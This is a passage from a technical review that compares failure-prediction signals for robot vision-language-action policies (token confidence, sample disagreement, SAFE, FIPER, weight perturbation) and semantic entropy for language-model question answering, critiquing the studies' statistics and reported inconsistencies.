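The violation rates are also inconsistent. The ten task rates average 4.9%, but the same table gives an overall rate of 8.6%, and the text mentions task rates of up to 24%. The preprint also lists different force levels for the two policies, such as 250 newtons for butter with OpenVLA-OFT and 313 with π0-FAST. These levels should not depend on the policy, because the preprint says they come from replayed expert demonstrations.

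### The comparison with temperature sampling

Singh and colleagues repeated the analysis with candidates that differed because of token-level temperature sampling.

| Score | Correlation with T | Correlation with violations | Rough AUROC for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.412 | −0.247 | 0.75 |
| Disagreement | 0.396 | −0.198 | 0.70 |
| Learned predictor | 0.078 | −0.401 | 0.91 |

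The last column uses the same conversion as before. It assumes that the violation rate was again 8.6%, which the preprint does not state, and that each score points in the useful direction. Under these assumptions, the free signals go from near guessing to moderately informative, and the learned predictor is still much better.

It is unclear whether they do point in the useful direction. In the preprint, a higher score from the learned predictor means more danger, so the score should correlate positively with violations. The correlation is negative in both experiments, and the preprint doesn't explain why. Perhaps Singh and colleagues coded safe decisions as 1 and violations as 0. If they did this for all three scores, more disagreement went with more violations, which is the useful direction. If the reversal affects only the predictor, more disagreement went with fewer violations, and an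 operator who stopped the arm when candidates disagreed would stop it at the safer moments.

The fall from 0.98 to 0.41 is also hard to interpret, because the preprint apparently never states which temperatures it used. The two correlations therefore come from one chosen range of σ and an unknown range of T.

If a higher T causes both more disagreement and more violations, the two will correlate across pooled temperatures even if disagreement carries no information about individual scenes. A rough calculation suggests that T is not the only link. If it were, and the ranks were related linearly, a score's correlation with violations would equal its correlation with T multiplied by T's correlation with violations. T would then have to correlate with violations at 0.60 to explain the confidence result and at 0.50 to explain the disagreement result, but the maximum possible at a violation rate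 of 8.6% is 0.49. Differences between tasks could still account for some or all of the correlation. Correlations within each task at each fixed T would show whether the scores track violations apart from the effects of T and task, but the preprint does not report them.

A more basic problem is that Singh and colleagues say they sampled "OpenVLA-OFT's discrete action tokens", but the usual OpenVLA-OFT has none. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes the model's output as a deterministic regression. Singh and colleagues may have used a variant that kept the token output, or the original OpenVLA, but they do not say so.

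An appendix to the preprint adds to the confusion by attributing token sampling to OpenVLA-OFT and flow matching to π0-FAST. The second attribution is also wrong. *FAST* (2025) introduced the method π0-FAST uses to write actions as tokens. The method converts a chunk of actions into frequency components, rounds them and compresses the result into a short token sequence. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes π0-FAST as generating these tokens one after another, and contrasts it with flow models. π0-FAST would have been the natural choice for the temperature test, but the preprint reports that test only for OpenVLA-OFT.

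The result for added noise holds despite these problems because algebra supports it. The result for temperature sampling has no algebraic support, and it is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with a clearly identified model.

### Where the randomness enters

When a program adds noise after the policy, it chooses σ and ξ without regard to the observation. For a given σ, the disagreement between candidates is therefore statistically independent of the observation, and no later processing can use it to tell whether the scene is familiar, ambiguous or dangerous. When the randomness passes through the policy's own distribution, the amount of disagreement can vary with the observation.

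A policy that has learned to lift a mug by the rim or by the handle will produce both grasps when sampled. If a program instead takes one rim grasp and adds a little noise to it eight separate times, it gets eight slightly different rim grasps. They differ only because of the noise, so they disagree as much as eight noisy copies of a grasp for a box that can sensibly be lifted only one way.

If the robot executes the noisy candidates, the added noise is part of the spread of its behaviour. A signal that rises with σ then correctly indicates more varied actions, but it is measuring a value that the engineer set.

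The rule depends on where the noise enters, whatever the noise's distribution. A flow-matching policy also starts from normally distributed noise, but the images and the instruction affect how it turns that noise into an action. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty*, disagreement between actions sampled this way from π0.5, a flow-matching policy, predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.814 over 12 altered sets of LIBERO tasks. Adding noise to the model's weights worked somewhat better.

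When the randomness passes through the policy, disagreement between samples can carry information about the input, but it may not. If the policy's distribution had the same width for every input, the disagreement would be as uninformative as disagreement from added noise.

Some systems draw samples from the policy and then add noise with standard deviation σ to each number in them. If V is the total variance of the policy's own samples for the current observation, the expected total variance of the noisy candidates is V + 56σ² for chunks of 56 numbers. An engineer who knows σ can subtract 56σ², but this works poorly when the noise is large. At σ = 0.20 the added variance is 2.24, and with eight candidates its estimate varies by about 0.16 by chance, enough to hide a policy variance of 0.1. At σ = 0.02 the chance variation is only 0.0016. Measuring disagreement before adding the noise is simpler.

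### What RoboMonkey and MG-Select do

Singh and colleagues say that earlier work claimed a link between the free signals and policy uncertainty, but neither of the two systems they cite supports the claim in that form. Those systems, RoboMonkey and MG-Select, both generate several candidate actions and execute the best.

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) bases the size of its noise on the spread of actions sampled from the policy. In their real-robot tests, the researchers drew five actions from OpenVLA at a temperature of 1.0, fitted a normal distribution to the five movements, and drew 16 new candidates from it. A separately trained model then picked the one to execute. They do not use the spread or the token probabilities to measure uncertainty.

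Disagreement between the 16 candidates does depend on the observation, because the fitted distribution is wider when the five actions differ more. But it can't reveal more than the five original samples did, and some information is lost. The system sets the gripper by majority vote, so if three samples open it and two close it, all 16 candidates open it and don't show the split. A normal distribution also places candidates between distinct options. If half of the sampled hand positions lie at one point and half at a point 8 cm away, about 38% of the new candidates will fall within 2 cm of the midpoint, where the policy put none. With a deterministic policy, the five actions would be identical and the fitted distribution would have no width.

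Noise can help find a good action even when it doesn't measure uncertainty. Kwok and colleagues took 1,000 situations from recorded robot demonstrations and measured how close the best of many candidate actions came to the expert's. When they drew more than 100 actions uniformly at random, without any policy, the best one was closer to the expert's than OpenVLA's single most likely action. This assumes a judge that always finds the best candidate. On a real robot, with their trained judge, the full system succeeded in 60% of runs on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone.

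MG-Select comes closer to the claim, because it does use the policy's own probabilities as a measure of confidence. But Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that plain likelihood is not effective in general. They say that fine-tuned robot policies often memorise their demonstrations and put so much probability on a few tokens that repeated samples come out the same. Samples may then agree because the policy has memorised its demonstrations, whether or not the action suits the scene.

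Their alternative compares two predictions from the same model. The first, P, uses the full input. The second, Q, hides the instruction, the robot's own state or both. The system samples several candidates by temperature and scores each one by

C = Σ_i KL(Q_i ‖ P_i)

where i runs over the tokens of the action and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. A high score means that the hidden information made a large difference to the prediction. The system executes the candidate with the highest score. All the randomness passes through the policy, so the score can respond to the scene.

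Jang and colleagues compared ways of choosing an action on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. They used a version of π0-FAST that they had also trained on inputs with parts missing.

| Method | Candidates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 1 | 42.7% |
| One sample at T = 0.5 | 1 | 43.8% |
| Highest likelihood | 4 | 46.8% |
| MG-Select | 4 | 48.1% |

Plain likelihood helped to choose between candidates, despite the paper's criticism of it. Each rate is an average over 3,600 runs (50 trials per task for each of three random seeds), so its standard error is about 0.8 points if the runs are independent. The gain from likelihood over a single sample is probably real, but the further gain from MG-Select could be due to chance.

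MG-Select's results also depend on settings an engineer has to choose. It flattens Q with a separate temperature, and the success rate on the same tasks was 43.8% with this temperature at 2, 48.1% at 4 and 45.5% at 8. Summing the score over all tokens gave 44.5%, compared with 48.1% for only the first five. Jang and colleagues tried several settings for each set of tasks and reported the best result, which favours their method.

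They also compared MG-Select with RoboMonkey's trained judge on four other simulated tasks, using the same number of candidates and no added noise. The judge reached 50.7% and MG-Select 50.3%, compared with 46.9% for the policy alone. The judge and MG-Select had 288 runs each, so the standard error is about 3 points, which is too large to tell which of the two is better.

These experiments compare candidates for the same observation. A score must also be comparable between observations if it is to be used to warn an operator that all four candidates will fail, and Jang and colleagues did not test whether theirs is.

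## Predicting failed tasks in robot policies

Singh and colleagues learned little from disagreement between samples because noise added after a policy has chosen its action can't reflect the scene. Other researchers have sampled from the policy itself or read its token probabilities, then compared the resulting scores with whether the robot finished its task.

### Three kinds of score on the same policies

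*SAFE* has the broadest comparison. It tests OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, with 50 runs per task. OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of runs, π0-FAST in 60% and π0 in 85%. The paper also tests a reimplementation of π0 on SimplerEnv, a simulator that copies two real robot set-ups, with four tasks for each robot.

The SAFE paper compares token confidence and sample disagreement with a learned predictor of the same name. The predictor uses activations from the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into an action. SAFE-MLP scores each step with a small network and adds up the scores, while SAFE-LSTM uses a small network with a memory of earlier steps. On LIBERO-10, the researchers trained both versions on about 210 labelled runs of seven "seen" tasks and tested them on three "unseen" ones, then repeated this with other random splits.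 The disagreement scores used ten sampled actions at every step, and the token scores used one.

LIBERO ends a run when the robot completes the task or time runs out, so a detector could perfectly separate successful runs from failed ones just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one before scoring it.

The table shows AUROC on unseen tasks.

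| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum negative log-probability | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.62 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.54 |
| Total variance of actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

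The averages for the token scores cover only two policies, because π0 has no tokens. Restricting the other scores to the same two policies hardly changes the results, with total variance averaging 0.70 and SAFE-MLP 0.77.

The averages combine very different results for different policies. Token confidence is close to guessing for OpenVLA but somewhat informative for π0-FAST. Total variance does slightly better than either learned predictor for π0 but clearly worse on SimplerEnv, which accounts for much of the predictors' overall lead. Without SimplerEnv, SAFE-MLP's lead over total variance falls from 7 points to 4. Results also depend heavily on which tasks are held out. For π0-FAST, the standard deviation between splits was 0.14 for the maximum negative log-probability and 0.12 for total variance, so the ranking of methods on this policy could change if three different tasks were held out.

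On LIBERO-10, each AUROC pools three unseen tasks, so a method can raise its AUROC by identifying the harder tasks. SAFE-MLP, the learned predictor, may do this. In one split with π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when it could have had little information beyond the task and the starting scene. On SimplerEnv, the researchers held out one task per robot and scored the robots separately, so those AUROCs compare runs of the same task. SAFE-MLP's advantage over disagreement was largest there.

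The real-robot test avoids this problem in another way. Every task had as many failures as successes, so knowing the task gives no information about the outcome. On unseen tasks, the four token scores for π0-FAST ranged from 0.46 to 0.54, which is about the same as guessing. SAFE-MLP, the learned predictor, reached 0.87 on seen tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones. It was still the best method tested, but an engineer who moves it to a new task should expect it to lose most of its advantage over guessing. The researchers left out the disagreement scores that need several samples because they were too slow for the real robot, so we don't know how those scores would do in this cleaner test.

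### What the variance of actions responds to

Total variance adds up the variances of all the numbers in an action, so the numbers with the widest range dominate the sum. For π0 on LIBERO-10, the variance of the gripper command alone gave the same AUROC as the total, 0.75, while the variance of the hand's position gave 0.55 and its rotation 0.61. A gripper command usually swings between fully open and fully closed, while the hand moves only a little at each step, so the total probably measured little besides disagreement about the gripper. For π0-FAST, position variance predicted failure better than gripper variance, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.74. Anyone who uses total variance should therefore check each component separately, since changing the units can change which one the score reflects.

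A second weakness of variance is that it can be large even when every sample is a good action. With the two ways of grasping a mug, it is large because the two groups of samples are far apart. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* argues that when a policy is likely to fail, its samples instead scatter between and around the sensible options, and measures this scatter with what it calls action-chunk entropy.

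The method divides space into cells and counts how many of the sampled hand positions fall into each. It then calculates the entropy with the cluster entropy formula, using cells in place of groups and logarithms to base 2. It does this separately for each time step in the chunk and adds up the results. Treating the steps separately keeps the number of cells small, so a few dozen samples are enough to fill them.

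In the earlier example of samples split evenly between two points 8 cm apart, the variance is 16 cm² and the entropy is 1 bit. If eight samples are instead spread evenly over 8 cm, each in its own 1 cm cell, the variance falls to about 5 cm² but the entropy rises to 3 bits. The choice between two grasps is therefore more uncertain than the scatter when measured by variance, but less uncertain when measured by entropy.

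The choice still affects entropy, since one tight group would score 0 bits. The method accounts for this by setting its alarm threshold from successful runs, which already contain such choices. If the demonstrations were very varied, the threshold will be high and the detector may miss failures, as the paper acknowledges.

An engineer also has to choose the size of the cells. If the cells are very large, all the samples fall into one and the entropy is zero for every scene. If they are very small, each sample gets its own cell and the entropy always equals the logarithm of the number of samples. The cluster entropy in *SAFE* has a similar setting, the distance at which two actions count as different. The best value was 0.01 for OpenVLA, 0.2 for π0-FAST and 1 on SimplerEnv. Choosing this value required labelled runs, although the entropy itself can be computed without labels.

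FIPER, the full detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime*, combines action-chunk entropy with a score that rises when the camera images look unfamiliar, and it raises an alarm only if both are high. The researchers tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so random guessing gives 0.5.

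| Detector | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images only | 89% | 45% | 0.67 |
| Action-chunk entropy only | 92% | 56% | 0.74 |
| Both (FIPER) | 92% | 65% | 0.78 |

Entropy alone would have interrupted 44% of the successful runs. Adding the second score cut this to 35% without missing more failures on average. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's time window and type of threshold by its results in these same five environments. Each real task had only 20 test runs. The policies were small and trained for a single task, and the largest sample counts (256 per decision) would take a lot of compute for a VLA.

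FIPER's comparison also leaves out plain variance, so it doesn't show that entropy is better than variance. In *SAFE*, the two were about equal on average (0.69 for cluster entropy and 0.71 for variance). The perturbation experiments described below compare them more directly, and entropy did better on 8 of 12 sets of tasks.

### Agreement with the previous plan

Samples can also disagree across time. A policy that predicts 16 actions and carries out the first eight has already predicted the next eight. After a new observation, it predicts those eight again. STAC (statistical temporal action consistency) draws many samples at both moments and measures how far apart the two sets are over the eight actions they share. A large distance means that the new observation has changed the policy's predicted actions. This might be a sign of trouble, but it also happens in normal operation. Before a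 robot moves towards either the rim or the handle of a mug, half of its samples may head for each. Once it has moved towards the rim, nearly all of them head there, and STAC registers a large change although nothing is wrong.

STAC's results vary by model and task. In *SAFE*, with ten samples per step, it had the best AUROC of any method for π0-FAST on unseen tasks (0.85) but was slightly worse than guessing for π0 (0.48). It can't be applied to OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime*, STAC caught only 9% of failures in a sorting task with several valid orders, while action-chunk entropy caught 76%. But STAC also raised fewer false alarms in that task (14% against 46%), and the two methods had the same balanced accuracy in a task of pushing a T-shaped block.

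Another version compares only one sample from each moment, which adds almost no computation for a policy that predicts overlapping chunks. In simulation it averaged 0.74, against 0.65 for the ten-sample version. On the real robot it fell to 0.38 for unseen tasks, which means that failed runs tended to look more consistent than successful ones. A robot that has frozen would produce that pattern, though the researchers don't say whether this was the cause.

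### Changing the weights instead of the samples

All of these disagreement scores come from one set of weights. In terms of the variance split introduced at the start, they estimate the spread within a single version of the policy and leave out the disagreement between plausible versions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* tries to capture the missing term without training more policies. It makes slightly altered copies of the trained one:

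W_k = W + (σ/√d) A_k B_kᵀ

Here W is one of the policy's weight matrices, d is its number of inputs, and A_k and B_k are random matrices with 64 columns each. Multiplying these two thin matrices gives a change with the same dimensions as W without storing a full matrix of random numbers. As before, σ sets the strength of the noise, which is now in the weights.

The main tests used π0.5, a flow-matching policy. For each observation, the researchers ran the original policy and four altered copies from the same starting noise, then computed the variance of the five actions. The robot always carried out the original's action. For comparison, the researchers also kept the weights fixed, drew five samples with different starting noise, and computed the samples' variance and action-chunk entropy.

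They ran all three scores on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the LIBERO tasks by moving objects or changing their appearance or the surroundings. There were 12 altered sets with 500 runs each. The table gives AUROC for four of them and the average of all 12.

| Tasks and alteration | Success rate | Resampled noise, variance | Resampled noise, entropy | Altered weights, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, objects moved | 44% | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.961 |
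| Object, objects moved | 21% | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.640 |
| Goal, new surroundings | 52% | 0.736 | 0.906 | 0.874 |
| LIBERO-10, new appearance | 67% | 0.849 | 0.914 | 0.878 |
| Average of 12 sets | 58% | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.866 |

Variance across altered weights predicted failure better than variance across resampled noise on all 12 sets. Some of the gaps are small, so this consistency is better evidence than any single gap. Drawing more samples would probably not have closed the gap, since going from two samples to five barely changed the average for resampled noise (0.806 and 0.814). That is what one would expect if the samples already measured the spread within one version of the policy well enough.

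The advantage over entropy is much less clear. Altered weights and entropy each did better on six of the 12 sets, and without the second row of the table their averages would be 0.886 and 0.880. Changing only the summary, from variance to entropy, recovered more than half of the difference between resampling noise and altering weights. The study doesn't report the entropy of the altered copies' actions, which would show whether combining the two changes improves prediction further.

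In the second row, both scores from resampled noise were no better than guessing, although the policy failed in 79% of runs, possibly because it confidently reached for where the objects had been in training. The study shows this kind of failure in another set, where the robot picked up a bowl and put it down where the plate used to be. Samples from such a policy would agree on the wrong movement. Disagreement between the altered copies predicted failure a little better, but 0.640 is still weak.

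All of these AUROC values may be too high, because the study gives each run its highest score over the whole run and describes no correction for length. Failed runs last longer, which gives them more chances to reach a high score. If failed runs had twice as many steps as successful ones, a meaningless score drawn afresh at every step would reach an AUROC of 0.67. The effect should be similar for all the methods in the table, so it matters more for the size of the values than for the comparison between them. (FIPER's researchers noticed the same effect in scores that add up over time, which seemed to recognise failures mainly by their length.)

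A good AUROC also didn't guarantee a useful alarm. The researchers set each method's threshold from 50 successful runs on the unaltered tasks, aiming for at most 5% false alarms on those tasks. On the Object tasks with a new appearance, entropy had an AUROC of 0.848 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.537, close to chance. Entropy ranked the runs well, but the threshold set on familiar scenes didn't suit the new ones. Altered weights had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on the same runs.

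### Is the weight noise another σ problem?

The main LIBERO-PRO tests used σ = 0.6. Since σ multiplies the noise here as it did in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the score could in principle be measuring the engineer's choice again. For small changes, the action of an altered copy is approximately

a_k(x) ≈ a(x) + σ J(x) E_k

where x is the observation, E_k is the random change in the weights at σ = 1, and J(x) describes how strongly the action responds to changes in the weights. Subtracting one copy from another removes a(x), as before, but J(x) remains. The variance is therefore about σ² times a quantity that depends on the observation. Doubling a small σ multiplies every score by four and leaves their order unchanged, so the threshold has to change but the AUROC should not.

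This holds only while the changes are small. A large σ damages the copies, and their disagreement then mostly reflects the damage. The sensitivity tests are consistent with this. On unaltered LIBERO-10 tasks, the AUROC for π0.5 was stable between σ = 0.5 and 0.6 and highest at 0.6 (0.892). For OpenVLA-OFT, it was stable between 0.01 and 0.1 and highest at 0.05 (0.958). On a real robot, a version of π0.5 trained to put a cup in a box gave the following results.

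| σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.400 |

These values come from only 20 successful and 10 failed runs, with a standard error of about 0.1, so the first three are indistinguishable. The fall to 0.400 is harder to attribute to chance. In simulation, σ = 0.6 worked best for π0.5, but on the real robot the score became worse than guessing at half that strength for the same kind of policy. The problem is milder than with noise added to actions because the score does carry information about the scene, but only within a range of σ that differs between policies and even between versions of one policy. The paper accurately calls its method "training-free", but finding that range required labelled failures, so anyone using the method on a new robot will first need to record some failures on it.

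The score is better described as a measure of sensitivity to the weights, which may correlate with model uncertainty without being an estimate of it. Plausible versions of a policy have to fit the training data, but random changes to the weights don't ensure this, because they are just as large in directions that the data constrain tightly as in directions that the data leave open. The study also didn't check the score against separately trained policies.

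The study's score also differs from the second term of the variance split because it compares the copies' actions for one shared starting noise, not their average actions. Suppose that every copy picks the rim half the time and the handle half the time, but the boundary between starting noises that lead to the rim and those that lead to the handle differs slightly from copy to copy. The average actions are identical, so the second term is zero. Yet for a starting noise close to the boundary, some copies will pick the rim and others the handle, and the score will be high, so an ambiguous scene can raise this score too.

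After choosing σ = 0.1, the researchers tested the robot with a cup of a different colour. It succeeded in 30 runs and failed in 20. Altered weights had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for the variance of resampled actions and 0.716 for entropy. With only 20 failures, the difference between altered weights and resampling isn't reliable. A detector of unfamiliar images did best, with 0.948, although it had averaged 0.736 on LIBERO-PRO. The methods' ranking in the simulator doesn't carry over to this robot.

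### More favourable evidence for token confidence

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, reach a more favorable conclusion about token probabilities than *SAFE*. They tested four policies that output tokens, OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, on four sets of LIBERO tasks. Including some compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of policy and task set, with 500 runs each. They averaged the probability of the chosen token across the parts of the action and treated the result as the predicted probability of success. In the main tests they used only the first action, before the robot had moved. OpenVLA chose the most likely token for each part of the action, so random sampling could not affect its confidence.

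Their main measure was expected calibration error. They sorted the runs by confidence, divided them into 12 equal groups, and averaged the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate. A group with an average confidence of 90% and a success rate of 60% has a gap of 0.30.

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the tasks where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend, perhaps because their tokens represent compressed movements rather than single dimensions of an action. Zollo and Zemel conclude that token probabilities can already be informative about success.

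Part of this pattern would appear even if confidence carried no information about individual runs. A policy that is always about 90% confident will look well calibrated on tasks where it succeeds 90% of the time and badly calibrated where it succeeds 50%. Zollo and Zemel tested for this by giving every run in a combination the same average confidence. They report that the match between average confidence and success rate explains some but not all of the trend. They also found that the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, rose with the failure rate for all four policies. That is unsurprising, because even a constant forecast equal to the true success rate scores 0.09 when 10% of runs fail and 0.24 when 40% do.

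Calibration also depends on temperature. Raising T lowers the confidence of every action, and engineers use this to correct overconfident models, a method called temperature scaling. A low calibration error at T = 1 therefore means that the scale of the probabilities happens to match the success rate on those tasks. Zollo and Zemel got better results than with temperature scaling by fitting a separate correction for each dimension of the action, since the calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. This took 100 labelled runs for each combination.

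Another of their methods, which needs no labels, has a language model rephrase each instruction in 20 ways ("lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl") and averages the policy's confidence over all of them. This cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%, with smaller and less stable gains for the other policies. The 20 extra passes through the policy take more computation than the ten samples used for the disagreement scores, but they can run in parallel.

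They also followed OpenVLA's confidence through each run. Calibration improved until about halfway, then stopped improving or got worse. The difference in confidence between successful and failed runs was also largest near the middle. Token probabilities describe the next action and are only indirectly linked to the outcome of the whole task. Towards the end of a run, for example, a policy that has already knocked over a bottle may assign high probability to its next movement even though the task has failed.

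### Why the studies disagree

*SAFE* finds that OpenVLA's token confidence predicts failed tasks at close to chance level, while Zollo and Zemel find it informative. Both findings can be true, because *SAFE* evaluates ranking and Zollo and Zemel evaluate calibration.

The gap that Zollo and Zemel found in the middle of a run comes closer to conflicting with SAFE's results, since a score that separates successes from failures should have an AUROC above 0.5. The timing of the comparison may explain it. Zollo and Zemel matched runs by the percentage completed, and failed runs in LIBERO last until the time limit. The halfway point of a failed run therefore comes later, often much later, than that of a successful one, and by then the robot may already have dropped the object. SAFE compared runs of a task at the same number of steps and stopped at the length of the shortest run. This removes the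 advantage of measuring failed runs later, but it also misses any warning that comes after that point. The tasks also differ, since Zollo and Zemel's analysis over time covered the Spatial, Object and Goal tasks, while SAFE's covered only the longer LIBERO-10 tasks.

Disagreement about the hand's position shows a similar contrast. Its variance was barely informative for π0 in *SAFE* (0.55), while its entropy did well for π0.5 in the perturbation study (0.843). The difference may come from the switch from variance to entropy, or from the longer failed runs. It may also arise because LIBERO-PRO mixes scenes the policy can handle with altered ones it can't, and large differences between scenes are easier to detect than a chance error in a familiar scene. Testing variance and entropy on the same π0 runs, cut to the same length, would separate these explanations.

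Detectors of unfamiliar images vary even more than the free signals. The same basic method, which trains one network to imitate another on familiar observations and then checks for errors, had an AUROC of 0.47 for OpenVLA on unseen tasks and 0.948 for the robot with the new cup. A new task is unfamiliar in every run, whether the robot succeeds or not, so unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure on unseen tasks. It can be a good predictor when there is only one task and one change.

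Sampling temperature could explain some of the remaining differences, but none of the main comparisons varies it. *SAFE* apparently doesn't state what temperature OpenVLA and π0-FAST used for their ten samples. At a low temperature, a policy fine-tuned on a few hundred demonstrations might give nearly identical samples for most scenes, so OpenVLA's poor cluster entropy result of 0.51 could be due to the temperature as much as to the policy.

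## Detecting wrong answers from language models

None of the main robot comparisons varied the sampling temperature, but researchers have done so for question answering. Short factual answers are also easier to grade than robot runs, because each one is right or wrong and the grade doesn't depend on a time limit.

### Semantic entropy step by step

The best-known disagreement score for text is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. It groups answers that mean the same thing and applies the cluster entropy formula to the groups.

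Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, use the example of a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. Suppose a program draws ten answers and gets "Shylock" four times, "Shylock in The Merchant of Venice" twice, "He serves Shylock" once, "Bassanio" twice and "Jessica" once. A second, smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. This leaves three groups, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

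−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.80

Without grouping, there would be five different texts and an entropy of 1.47. Most of the difference comes from the different ways of saying "Shylock", which are not evidence of whether the model knows the answer.

Another version weights each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If that mean is 0.9 for the Shylock answers and 0.5 for the other three, the shares become 81%, 13% and 6%, and the entropy falls to 0.61. This version includes token confidence in the disagreement score, so it needs access to log-probabilities, which simple counting does not.

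The result also depends on the model that does the grouping. If it failed to match "Shylock in The Merchant of Venice" with "Shylock", the entropy in the example would rise to 1.22. Lamb and colleagues converted numbers and dates to a standard form before grouping, because they found that such models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", or two ways of writing the same date. They then checked the groups for 100 questions and judged 94% of them correct. In most of the errors, the model had put differently worded refusals, such as "I am not sure", in separate groups.

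### A test at three temperatures

Lamb and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They used 2,000 test questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which the model must answer from memory, and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. For every question they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1, at 0.5 and at a value fitted to that model and dataset.

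The table gives the AUROC of the count-based entropy for Qwen, with the temperatures as the paper labels them.

| Questions | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T | Value of fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 2.41 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 | 1.75 |

The same score can therefore be close to guessing or moderately good at detecting wrong answers to the same questions, depending on the temperature. Qwen answered about 94% of the SQuAD questions correctly, which leaves only about 110 wrong answers and gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.03. The improvement on SQuAD is much larger than that, but the last increase on TriviaQA, from 0.834 to 0.853, is less certain.

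According to the paper's labels, the AUROC falls between the two fixed temperatures, T = 0.5 and T = 1, then recovers at the fitted temperatures, which are higher than both. The paper doesn't explain this odd pattern, but its other results suggest that the labels of the two fixed temperatures are swapped.

Lamb and colleagues used the share of answers in the largest group as a probability of being right. On TriviaQA, Qwen's calibration error was 0.308 at the setting labelled T = 1, 0.165 at T = 0.5 and 0.080 at the fitted temperature. Lowering the temperature makes samples agree more, which should increase an overconfident model's calibration error, but Qwen's error was smaller at 0.5 than at 1.

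The results for Mistral also suggest this. Its fitted temperature for this measure on TriviaQA was 1.18, much closer to 1 than to 0.5, but its calibration error at that temperature was 0.064, compared with 0.062 at the setting labelled 0.5 and 0.175 at the setting labelled 1. For five other ways of computing the group shares, the fitted temperature was exactly 1.00, and in four of them the results match those labelled 0.5 to within the reported error.

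If the labels are swapped, Qwen's AUROC rises steadily with temperature in all three collections. The fitted temperature is the best of the three either way, but 1 would then be better than 0.5 instead of worse. Until someone repeats the test, these results are not reliable evidence that sampling at 0.5 works better than sampling at 1.

Temperature also affects which answers are wrong, because in this test the system takes its answer from the largest group of samples. Lamb and colleagues ran a second version in which the system answered by choosing the most likely token at each step, so T affected only the samples used to compute the entropy. The AUROC on TriviaQA was almost the same as before (0.755, 0.833 and 0.849). On SQuAD the total gain shrank from 21 points to 12 (0.590, 0.653 and 0.707). So a large part of the effect comes from how temperature changes the entropy.

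Fitting the temperature requires labelled data. Lamb and colleagues chose the temperature that made the correct answers to about 60,000 questions per collection as likely as possible, though a single number could probably be fitted with far fewer. Fitting for likelihood also doesn't guarantee a better ranking. For Mistral on Natural Questions, moving from the setting labelled 0.5 to the fitted temperature reduced the calibration error of the largest group's share from 0.087 to 0.055, but it also lowered the share's AUROC from 0.748 to 0.728.

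A more flexible correction, which used an extra network to choose a separate temperature for every token, did worse. On SQuAD, it brought Qwen's AUROC to only 0.579. Lamb and colleagues think the network learned to fit common filler words that carry little of an answer's meaning.

### Why the quality depends on temperature

Disagreement between a language model's samples depends on its logits, whereas comparing actions with added noise cancelled out the policy's own action. If the sampling temperature T is the same for every question, differences in expected disagreement between questions come from the model's own distributions. These differences help detect errors to the extent that the model spreads its answers more widely on questions it gets wrong.

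But temperature still affects how well a small number of samples shows those differences. Suppose there are two kinds of question, and every question has two possible answers that differ in one token. At T = 1, the model gives its preferred answer to "firm" questions 95% of the time, and that answer is right. It gives its preferred answer to "shaky" questions 80% of the time, and that answer is wrong. The program draws ten answers to each question and counts how many disagree with the majority.

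| T | Preferred answer, firm | Preferred answer, shaky | All ten agree, firm | All ten agree, shaky | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 94% | 97% | 55% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 60% | 11% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 81% | 67% | 13% | 2% | 0.76 |

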